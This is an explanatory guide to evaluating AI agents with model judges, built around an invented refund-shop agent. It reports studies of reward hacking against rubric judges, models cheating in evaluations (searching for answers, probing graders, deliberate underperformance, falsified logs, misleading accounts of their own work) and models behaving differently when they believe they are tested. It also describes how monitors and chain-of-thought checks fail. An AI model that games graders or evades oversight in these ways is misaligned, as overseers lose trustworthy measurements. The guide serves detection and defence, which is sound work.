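Some of the judge's mistakes matter more than others. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) defines a fault's exposure as how often the model already produces it multiplied by how often the judge wrongly passes it. Suppose the refund agent overlooks a customer's question in 4% of conversations, and the judge wrongly passes half of those. The agent also misstates the policy in 0.1% of conversations, and the judge wrongly passes 90% of those. In 1,000 conversations, the judge wrongly passes about 20 with the first fault and about one with the second. Training is likely to reinforce the first fault sooner, although the judge is worse at spotting the second.

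Lyu and colleagues tested this by training a small model on mathematics problems with seven different judges. The model came to exploit a fault in 12 of the main runs, and each time the first fault it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's error rate alone identified that fault in only six of those runs. Training reinforces any fault that the model sometimes produces and the judge sometimes rewards, so the model can learn to exploit a fault without aiming to mislead the judge.

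The agent exploited the judge only on hard problems. If one of eight answers passes, its advantage is about 2.5, but if six pass, each gets about 0.5. On a hard problem, an answer that the judge passes by mistake is often the only one that passes, so it has a large effect on training.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to how well it resisted exploitation. The model exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three. The shop's 200 labels have the same weakness, because they may contain few examples of a fault that training later makes common. The experiment was partly artificial, because the faults were so rare in the original model that the researchers first trained it to produce them. In control runs without this step, no exploitation appeared within 300 training steps.

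### Weak and strong training judges

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied a more realistic case. They trained Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, to answer medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the training judge marked as met. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini (weak) or GPT-OSS-120B (strong). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as the reference but took no part in training.

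Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. They defined the **exploitation rate** as

weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria.

If the training judge newly credits 40 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 26 of them, the rate is 65%.

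| Training judge | Agreement with the panel (medicine, science) | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83%, 76% | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92%, 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar increase in the exploitation rate, of about 25 points in medicine.

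The rate also rises when genuine improvements become rarer, because undeserved credits then make up a larger share of new credits, so the number of undeserved credits may not have grown as fast as the rate. Scores on HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, suggest that quality did eventually fall. The model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.316 by step 450.

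### Three kinds of undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 undeserved credits by what had gone wrong. The refund examples here are invented.

| Kind of failure | Share | How it could look in the refund shop |
|---|---|---|
| The answer meets only part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The agent states the amount but never gets the customer's agreement |
| The judge treats something implied as if the agent had stated it | 34.6% | The agent mentions that the kettle was opened, and the judge infers that it explained the fee |
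| The judge accepts a loose match | 29.4% | The agent describes the refund rules in general, and the judge accepts this as the reason for this refund |

The weak judge gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both judges and changed little during training. A language model sorted the credits, so the shares are less certain than their decimal places suggest. They are still a reason for the shop to review its rubric. The repaired criterion for agreement has several parts, and the shop could require the judge to quote both the message that states the amount and the one that accepts it.

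*Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that an agent's own account of its work can also sway a judge. This is another reason to use database records and tool calls as evidence where possible.

### What the rubric leaves out

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model with the medical model trained with the strong judge. A panel of three judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%.

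When the judges graded without the rubric, they rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness on a 7-point scale, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The average answer had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Answers made more claims, and more of those claims were wrong. The rubrics probably encouraged this, since about 90% of their weight rewarded including something and only about 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. The evidence linking the rubrics to these changes is correlational, because the researchers didn't train a model on a more balanced rubric.

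The 78.4% figure may overstate the decline. Judges working without the rubric were instructed to rank a short, accurate answer above a longer one with several mistakes, which favoured the untrained model. The judges' preference was weaker on HealthBench questions, where the untrained model won about 57% of the comparisons counted.

The refund shop's rubric has a similar gap. It discourages false claims about the refund rules, but not a reply so long that the customer gives up reading it.

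### Could the panel share the judge's errors?

Mahmoud and colleagues call the exploitation rate a lower bound because they count a credit as undeserved only if all three panel judges reject it. But it is a lower bound only if the panel's unanimous rejections are almost always right. The rate comes out too high when all three panel judges wrongly reject something the training judge correctly credited, and too low when they make the same lenient mistake as the training judge.

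Mahmoud and colleagues checked the judges against medical and science experts, using other models' answers and different rubrics. The panel members had a macro F1 of 0.79 to 0.81 and the strong training judge had 0.80, so by this measure the panel was no better than the strong judge. There is little reason to assume that the panel is right when the two disagree, which makes the strong judge's 15% to 28% hard to interpret. The weak judge scored lower, at 0.75 to 0.76, and the HealthBench results also point to gaming in its case. They acknowledge that the panel may share errors with the training judges.

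Other evidence makes shared errors likely. In Kohli's study of nine judges, all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. By Kohli's formula, three judges with the same average correlation are equivalent to about 1.7 independent votes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that ordinary language models and the cheaper typed decision models also tend to be wrong on the same items, and that using the vendors' more capable models didn't remove the problem. A panel of judges from three companies is better than a single reference judge, but only human labels on the trained model's answers could show which errors all three judges share.

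### Building in a known bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, partly avoided this problem by adding a bias themselves. They trained Qwen3 4B with the reward

ordinary judge's score + 0.5 if the answer has a chosen irrelevant feature.

The feature might be certain words or a particular format. The researchers tracked the bonus and the ordinary score separately, so they could see when the model began to raise its bonus at the expense of the ordinary score.

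Gaming appeared in six of the eight settings tested (four features on each of two datasets), starting between step 68 and step 478. It tended to start earlier when the feature already accompanied good answers. In the refund shop, correct explanations may often quote the policy, so if a judge favoured quotations, the agent could quickly learn to exploit that.

The three models that had learned to pursue a bonus on the instruction-following data did worse on IFBench, an outside test of instruction following. They scored 23.7 to 27.3, compared with 31.7 for the untrained model and 33.3 for a model trained without the added bias. However, the lowest scorer of the three beat the model trained without the bias, 10.5 to 8.5, on Arena-Hard, another outside test, in which a language model compares answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge happened to favour the feature that training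 had encouraged. If so, a second judge can miss gaming even when it had no part in the training.

### Warning signs

The clearest sign of gaming is that the training judge's score rises while a held-out judge's score or the human pass rate stays flat or falls. A constant gap between two judges is less worrying, since one may be more lenient. If a judge is better than chance and its error rates stay fixed, its expected score rises and falls with the true pass rate. So if the scores of two judges that started out better than chance keep moving in opposite directions, the error rates of at least one have changed. The comparison doesn't show which one, so someone has to read the conversations where the judges disagree.

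Longer replies are another sign, especially when they also make more factual claims. Longer replies aren't always worse, so the shop could compare the number of factual claims per reply before and after tuning, then check a sample of the new claims against the policy.

Teams that train their own models have a further option. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then calculated how probable the same model found those answers with and without the rubric:

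gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it.

The gap moves towards zero as the model learns to answer as if it had the rubric. The gap tracked the panel's score closely (correlation 0.91 to 0.97 within each run), and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak judge, the gap stopped improving partway through training, though nothing in the training judge's score indicated that training should stop. The method needs no second judge, but it needs access to the model's probabilities, which a team using a commercial model may not have.

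Wang and colleagues built an agent that looks for gaming in the training logs. It sees the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, and compares early answers with late ones. It found gaming in all six runs, and the best version's estimate of when the gaming began was off by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors, which looked at each step separately, missed three of the six. The comparison included only runs in which gaming had occurred, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

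The refund shop could reasonably score every tuned version with a second judge from another model family, and save human labelling for the version it wants to release. Labelling 200 new conversations after every round of tuning would be too expensive, and the old labels wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Changing the rubric during training

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a random subset of each rubric's criteria at every training step to make the reward harder to exploit. A habit that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time. All answers to the same prompt are graded on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable, and the final evaluation uses the full rubric.

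Qwen3 models were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as a stronger reference judge. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical model's reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its score from GPT-4o-mini on the same questions rose to 72%. The table gives the reference scores for the 8-billion-parameter models.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine: peak | Medicine: average, steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
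|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropping half the criteria also reduced the share that the training judge credited and the reference judge rejected, from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine and from 37.3% to 29.5% in science. Dropping 60% lowered the medical score to 27.7%, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

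The largest gain in medicine, 3.0 points, came from the 4-billion-parameter model, but it may be due to chance. That model scored 23.2% without dropout and 26.2% with half the criteria dropped, but a second run with the same dropout setting scored 23.1%. The 7-point gain in science is larger than this variation between runs, but it comes from one run with dropout and one without.

Dropout also slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the reference score fell by 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. A team that can regularly check the model with a stronger judge may do better by keeping the version from when the reference score peaked.

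Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which weakens dropout. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a block. Their main comparisons show further gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the 2.8 comes from the same 4-billion-parameter medical setting in which ordinary dropout did 1.1 points better in an earlier pair of runs. The method suits long rubrics, and those in this study had nearly 30 criteria on average. The refund judge has only four, so dropping half would leave too little to grade.

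### Repairing the rubric first

A team can also look for gaps in the rubric before optimising anything. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a model to find poor answers that would satisfy every criterion. When a separate check confirmed that an answer was poor, the model revised the rubric to catch it. This process ran for up to seven rounds. The resulting rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, 3.1 percentage points above the best competing method. Models trained on these rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. The same language model wrote the poor answers, confirmed their faults and revised the rubric, so the process may have missed faults that the model can't recognise.

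The refund shop can do a small version of this by hand. Before tuning starts, someone who deals with customers describes a bad conversation that would pass all eight checks, such as one where the agent puts the reason for a smaller refund after ten paragraphs of accurate policy. The shop could then require the agent to give the reason in the first few sentences of the message that states the amount.

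## Finding cheating in transcripts that passed

Tuning an agent against the judge can produce undeserved passes. An agent can also cheat within a single attempt by reaching the goal through an action that the task's rules forbid. Suppose a customer of the refund shop can't remember the answer to their security question. The agent copies the answer from the customer's record and completes the identity check itself. It then gets the customer's agreement to the amount, issues the refund and explains it clearly. The conversation passes all eight checks, including the one that requires a successful identity check before the refund call, although the agent never verified who it was talking to.

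This definition doesn't depend on what the agent intended. CAISI (2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, argues that a test loses validity when a solution violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model intended. CAISI also counts unintended solutions as cheating when no written rule forbids them. The shop can use the narrower definition if it writes down its rules.

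### Right answers by a forbidden route

A judge that scores only the result can pass a cheating attempt because the result may be correct. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which agents had to work out which telecom records belonged together. One agent built a method from the data it had been given. Another found the hidden answers online and converted them into the required format. Both got full marks, and the final files alone could not show which agent had done the work.

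Anthropic found a similar problem in some internal tests, where Claude gained an unfair advantage on certain tasks by reading the git history (a log of code changes) left by earlier attempts. A grader that strictly follows Anthropic's advice to grade the result rather than the path can't detect this copying. A team can still let the agent choose its own path and add a separate check for forbidden actions.

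### The UK AI Security Institute's analysis

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations and published the results in July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that AISI tested five models. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that in each task, the model has to hack its way to a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated environment. The rules limit which systems it may attack and how. AISI counted any action outside those limits as cheating, and it didn't prompt any model to cheat.

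A language model reviewed the full record of each attempt, including the reasoning, and labelled the whole attempt and individual actions. AISI revised this reviewer several times to reduce false alarms. To estimate how much it missed, AISI tested it on examples of cheating found by hand. Such a test covers only the kinds of cheating that people had noticed, and AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds.

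Every model tried to cheat in some runs. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones, and AISI suspects that training methods matter more than capability. Common behaviours included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that weren't the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. A configuration error made one task impossible, and the model working on it tried to reach AISI's infrastructure from an outside service. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

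These counts are of attempts, many of which fail. AISI's staff review transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and to their knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated a published score. CAISI also found far more attempts than successes. In its hacking tasks, every model it tested tried at least once to guess the hidden string, and none succeeded.

AISI also tested two cheaper ways to detect cheating:

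- **Asking the model.** Models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but called it allowed, which may have been a genuine misunderstanding of the rules.
- **Reading its written reasoning.** Models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much to write before each action, rarely wrote anything before the ones that counted as cheating. In other cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

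An admission of cheating is still useful evidence, but reviewers shouldn't clear an attempt because the agent denies cheating or its reasoning record doesn't mention it. The refund shop's reviewers need to look at what the agent did.

### What cheating did to METR's measurement

Cheating can make a score impossible to interpret even when evaluators catch it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. This is the time people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

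METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some attempts, the model extracted information about hidden tests or expected answers. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
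| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underrate the model, which might have solved the task honestly if it had found no shortcut. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Excluding such attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

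METR instead relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model wasn't far beyond the state of the art. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's summary, though METR says their review didn't change its conclusions or tone. METR also warns that its prompts and the wording of its tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

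The refund shop has an easier choice because it wants to know how often customers get service that follows the policy. It should mark the conversation in which the agent answered the security question as failed, even if the agent could have handled the refund properly. To find out whether the agent can handle it properly, the shop has to close the loophole and run the task again.

### Isolating attempts and stating the rules

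Anthropic recommends starting every attempt from a clean environment. For the shop, this means restoring the test database, deleting notes and logs from earlier attempts, and storing the expected refund amounts where the agent can't read them. Leaks are easy to overlook. Wahi's contract agents found their answers in saved files, and CAISI learned that agents had found a solution accidentally left in a configuration file.

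The agent's instructions also need to state the rules. CAISI found that its own prompts left out some rules and made others too broad. One prompt banned looking up any additional information about a software flaw, although the evaluators thought it reasonable to download the program's source code. Rewriting the rules reduced false alarms from CAISI's reviewing model. The shop's instructions should say that only the customer may supply the security answer. Better still, the customer could type it into a form that the agent can't fill in.

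### Comparing claims with tool records

In the refund example, the agent might write, "Thanks, I've verified your identity." The tool log shows which answer the agent submitted, and code can check whether that answer appears in any of the customer's messages. If it doesn't, someone should read the conversation.

An agent's account of its work can mislead a careful reader. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a blog post based on a couple of days' work, peralice (2026) looked at runs by Claude Fable 5.2 that a grader had marked as cheating. The model's explanations made the grader seem wrong. But the numbers the model said it had used differed from those in its code, and the difference changed what the solution did.

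Reviewing models can make the same mistake. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) found that they often cleared an attempt because the user in the transcript had accepted the result, though a customer who thanks the agent doesn't know how it passed the identity check. They also cleared attempts because they relied too much on the agent's own understanding of what it had done.

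Records from outside the transcript can make cheating much easier to detect. When Zheng, Di and colleagues used records from the evaluation software to decide whether an agent had exploited a loophole, they were right 96% of the time, compared with 36% for a detector given only the transcript. Their system uses code to track events such as the transfer of files into scoring, and sends a language model only the parts that need interpretation.

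### A second judge for rule-breaking

Code can find only the tricks that someone has anticipated, so the shop also needs a second judge. It should read the whole transcript and tool log and decide only whether the agent did anything that the rules exclude. It shouldn't see the first judge's verdicts, because they could influence its own.

CAISI's reviewing models were more reliable when they were given the intended solution and examples of what did and didn't count as cheating. CAISI found it useful to start with models that flagged too much, because people could remove false alarms more easily than find missed cases. It also had the models cite message numbers so that people could check each flag quickly.

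The hardest part is telling cheating from honest failure. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) tested this on a task much like the shop's. An agent had to check four orders against delivery records, and its visible score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. It could raise the score dishonestly by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking an order complete without evidence. But an agent that misread a quantity could also get a score it didn't deserve.

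Of 60 attempts by a small agent, 14 involved cheating and 35 were honest failures. The reviewers used either a prompt that listed the two known tricks or one that defined manipulation as any action that raised the score without real progress.

| Reviewer | Cheating caught (of 14) | Honest failures wrongly flagged (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, list of tricks | 13 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general definition | 4 | 0 |
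| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, general definition | 9 | 1 |
| Two rules in code | 14 | 1 |

Changing the prompt made the small model either too suspicious or too lenient, while the more capable Gemini separated the two groups better. The code's catch rate is perfect partly because its two rules match the definitions used to label the attempts. The other catch rates are rough because there were only 14 cases of cheating.

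Giving these reviewers more evidence didn't help. When they also saw a summary of state changes, such as which orders had left the list, the small model with the list of tricks wrongly flagged 20 honest failures instead of 10, and Gemini with the general definition caught 9 cases instead of 11. This differs from the *BenchShield* result, perhaps because *BenchShield* leaves much of the comparison to code. The shop could do the same and use the second judge for questions that need interpretation.

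### How many passing transcripts to read

People should also read some of the transcripts with the highest scores, which for the shop are conversations that passed all eight checks. If a share r of them contain cheating, the chance that a random sample of n includes at least one is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

If 2% of the transcripts that passed contain cheating, a random sample of 50 has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of including at least one of them, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). At 20 minutes each, reading 150 transcripts takes 50 hours.

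| Share with cheating | Read 50 | Read 150 | Read 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 2% | 64% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 39% | 78% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 53% | 78% |

The true share varies widely between models and tasks. In CAISI's 2025 analysis of a coding benchmark, o4-mini passed the tests on 5 of 498 tasks with code that wouldn't have fixed the real problem. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports December 2026 results from the security company Gray Swan, which measured cheating in 25 scenarios and found rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A team with a different task can't assume any of these rates apply to it. Some models also cheat less when told that they are being tested, which a later section covers.

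If readers find no cheating in 150 random transcripts, evaluators can be about 95% confident that fewer than 2% of transcripts contain it. This assumes that readers recognise cheating whenever they see it. If they notice only half of it, a true share of 2% is as hard to detect as 1%, and the chance of finding at least one case in 150 transcripts drops from 95% to 78%.

Some transcripts are worth reading even if they fall outside the random sample. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, suggest reading successes that took suspiciously few steps, and transcripts from agents that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. The shop could add refunds that went through unusually quickly after a failed identity check. These targeted readings may find more cheating per hour, but the shop should leave them out when it estimates how common cheating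 is.

### Checking the reviewer

The second judge needs human validation, as the first does. Suppose 700 conversations pass all eight checks and 14 of them (2%) contain cheating. If the second judge flags 9 of those 14 and wrongly flags 3% of the other 686, or about 21, it flags about 30 conversations in total. That is more than twice the number that contain cheating, and most of the flags are wrong.

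Once people have read all 30 and confirmed 9, 9 is a lower bound on the number of cheats, because it leaves out the five the reviewer missed. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of cheating on programming problems, used this procedure. The researchers read every solution that any of their detection methods had flagged, so they could report how often each method raised a false alarm, but only a minimum for how often models cheated.

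To estimate how many cheats the reviewer missed, Dubois and colleagues advise sampling conversations that it did *not* flag. The shop would have 670 unflagged conversations, and a random sample of 150 would include at least one of the five missed cheats about 72% of the time. Each cheat found in the sample would represent about 4.5 among the 670. As with the earlier labels, the people reading shouldn't know which conversations were flagged.

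Someone should check the reviewer's explanations too. Kezendirane also tested a trick that no prompt had named, in which the agent added extra orders to its assignment and completed them. An agent that has finished two of its four orders scores 50%, but adding and finishing two more raises its score to 67%. In 30 scripted examples, Gemini usually described the extra work correctly but never flagged it, even when the prompt defined manipulation by its effect on the score. In a follow-up with 25 of these examples and 25 honest look-alikes, the small Llama model flagged all the cheats and none of the look-alikes when it saw the full log, but its explanations described actions that had never happened.

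The shop can plant known kinds of cheating in honest transcripts to give its reviewer more practice cases, but a good result on those won't apply to tricks nobody has thought of. Gemini caught all 10 scripted examples of the two known tricks.

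## Testing whether the agent behaves differently when graded

Searching transcripts for cheating works only if the agent cheats in the transcripts that someone reads. If the agent recognises the shop's test orders by their "TEST" numbers and follows the rules only on those, the test transcripts will show no cheating.

### Noticing a test, thinking about the grader, and acting on it

| | Example | Evidence for it |
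|---|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness | The agent concludes that order TEST-4417 isn't a real purchase | Its written reasoning or its internal activity |
| Metagaming | The agent wonders whether a grader will read the tool log | Its written reasoning |
| Changed behaviour | The agent asks for the customer's agreement on "TEST" orders and skips it on others | A comparison of its actions in both cases |

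Any of these can occur without the others. An agent may recognise a test and behave as usual, or wonder about a grader while serving a real customer. It may also treat "TEST" orders differently without mentioning them.

The term "metagaming" comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, March 2026), written with a researcher from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, applies the term to models that reason about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the task's story. A model can metagame without knowing whether it is being tested, and it can be wrong about the grader. For example, it may recognise a safety test but wrongly conclude that the grader rewards obeying every instruction.

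Developers often report that a model is aware of being tested without reporting how this affects its behaviour. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used a judge that read evidence of the model's internal activity. In 43% of audit transcripts, the judge found that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that these figures don't show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. The property that matters for a score is evaluation invariance, cheema's term for a model behaving the same whether or not it believes it is being tested.

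### Why a perfect judge doesn't solve this

Suppose the refund agent follows the policy in 90% of conversations when it believes it is in a test and in 70% when it doesn't. It believes this in 90% of the shop's test conversations and 2% of real ones. Its true pass rates are then

test: 0.90 × 90% + 0.10 × 70% = 88%

real use: 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 70% = 70.4%.

A judge that makes no mistakes will give the agent 88%, and correcting for judge error won't change that score. The score is accurate for the graded conversations, but it doesn't measure how the agent behaves when it isn't being graded.

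### How reasoning about graders grew in one training run

OpenAI's study tested successive versions of its o3 model during reinforcement learning aimed at capability, before any safety training. The alignment tests checked for honest and safe behaviour, for example by giving the model an impossible coding task and checking whether it claimed to have finished. The capability tests were hard engineering tasks.

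On the alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model stated some awareness of an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included no alignment tasks. On the capability tests, that share stayed at zero. Reasoning about grading and oversight in general rose on both, so a team that searched the engineering transcripts only for remarks about an alignment test would have missed that increase.

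Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise. In a test where the model was under pressure to falsify a log, metagaming became more common while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. But incentives did matter in a test where the model was told that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a threshold would block its release. Over the course of training, the model reasoned more and more about the evaluation. That increase didn't appear when scoring *below* the threshold would block release.

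The model also increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" to refer to graders or overseers outside the task, which the researchers noticed only through extensive manual reading. If the refund shop searched its agent's reasoning only for "test" and "grader", it would miss words like these.

More metagaming didn't bring better behaviour. The rate of misbehaviour stayed high or rose in many of the alignment tests. Later alignment training had mixed effects:

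- On the impossible coding task, metagaming barely fell, from 62.1% of attempts to 58.3%.
- On the test where high scores blocked release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misbehaviour, here deliberate underperformance, rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.
- On the log test, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and falsification from 95.2% to 0.7%.

OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the log result was the success it appears to be. The model may have learned to act honestly for good reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing about graders while still taking them into account.

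### Rare in real use, common in tests

Metagaming seems to be rare outside tests. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of OpenAI's internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the assistant's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. These rates can't be compared because they come from different models and use different units. In the confirmed cases, the model never showed that it knew it was in real use. The true rates could be somewhat higher because reviewers checked only flagged cases. The rates also cover only reasoning that the model wrote down.

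Rates in recent tests are far higher. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers the institute's tests of new models before release. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). A model can consider the possibility without believing it, and neither shows that the model acted differently. But if a model considers it in 96% of runs, only 4% are left for comparison.

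If a model doesn't mention that it is being tested, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models whose internal activity they could read. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on this activity to distinguish prompts that began "You are talking to a real user" from prompts that began "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They then tested whether the probe could separate real chat requests from benchmark questions.

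For every model, the best probe scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Yet a cautious judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The probe's score for a prompt also barely predicted whether the model would mention a test (the absolute correlation was below 0.19). Real chats and benchmark questions also differ in style and subject, so the probe may partly detect those differences. Still, pushing the models' internal activity towards the "evaluator" side made some models mention evaluation more often, which suggests that the probe had found something relevant.

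Written reasoning may become even less informative. OpenAI warned in March that metagaming might stop appearing in it. In November, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how well they control what they write. The researchers expect trends in both abilities to make more intelligent models harder to monitor.

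AISI's results also support this. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any reasoning, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the previous best was problems that would take about 6 minutes. Models have also become better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. According to the same report, OpenAI found that agents write noticeably less reasoning once they learn they are being monitored. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's post, adds that some of these changes came faster than the institute had expected.

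### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research found a way to study this without relying on what a model writes. They call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. In one example, which used a version of a model from late in training, a user asked for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

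A prompt like that is an unreliable test, because a suspicious model may not believe it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (July 2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, instead trained models on invented news articles, papers and textbooks written as if a particular fact were true. They made two copies of each model. One copy's documents described graders that reward list comprehensions, a compact way to write a loop in Python, and an opposing authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, that prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The measure is

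grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate in the second.

If the first copy used comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in favour of the grader's preference. A negative gap would mean that the model followed the other authority's preference. The opposing preference is essential. Without it, a model might write comprehensions because it assumed the user wanted them too, or because it had just processed so much text about them.

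The gap tended to grow from early to late versions of o3 from the capability training. It stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other. The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete the task. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether the documents had described a grader that rewards honesty or one that rewards completing the task. This made little difference for the early version. A test of falsified reports showed the same pattern.

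Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose habits they knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit its graders. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. A version of Kimi K2.5 trained for the same purpose changed much less, which matched Redwood's view that it had learned the habit less strongly. Højmark's team also trained three models, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each model sided most with whoever it was trained to please.

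The ordinary gpt-oss-120b already had a gap of 33 points, so the measure is better for comparing models than for declaring one a reward-seeker. The o3 versions had no safety training, so the finished product may behave differently. But the experiment shows that a model's honesty in a test can depend on its guess about the grading. Højmark and colleagues point out that even with a perfect grader, such a model could behave badly where nobody grades it.

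### One sentence about a benchmark

The refund shop probably can't retrain its agent on invented documents, but it can edit a prompt. In the November 2026 post on Claude Fable 5.2, peralice edited the prompt of a honeypot, a test environment that tempts the model to cheat. She added one sentence at the start: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

| Model | Cheated without the sentence | Cheated with it | Change |
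|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | −27 points |
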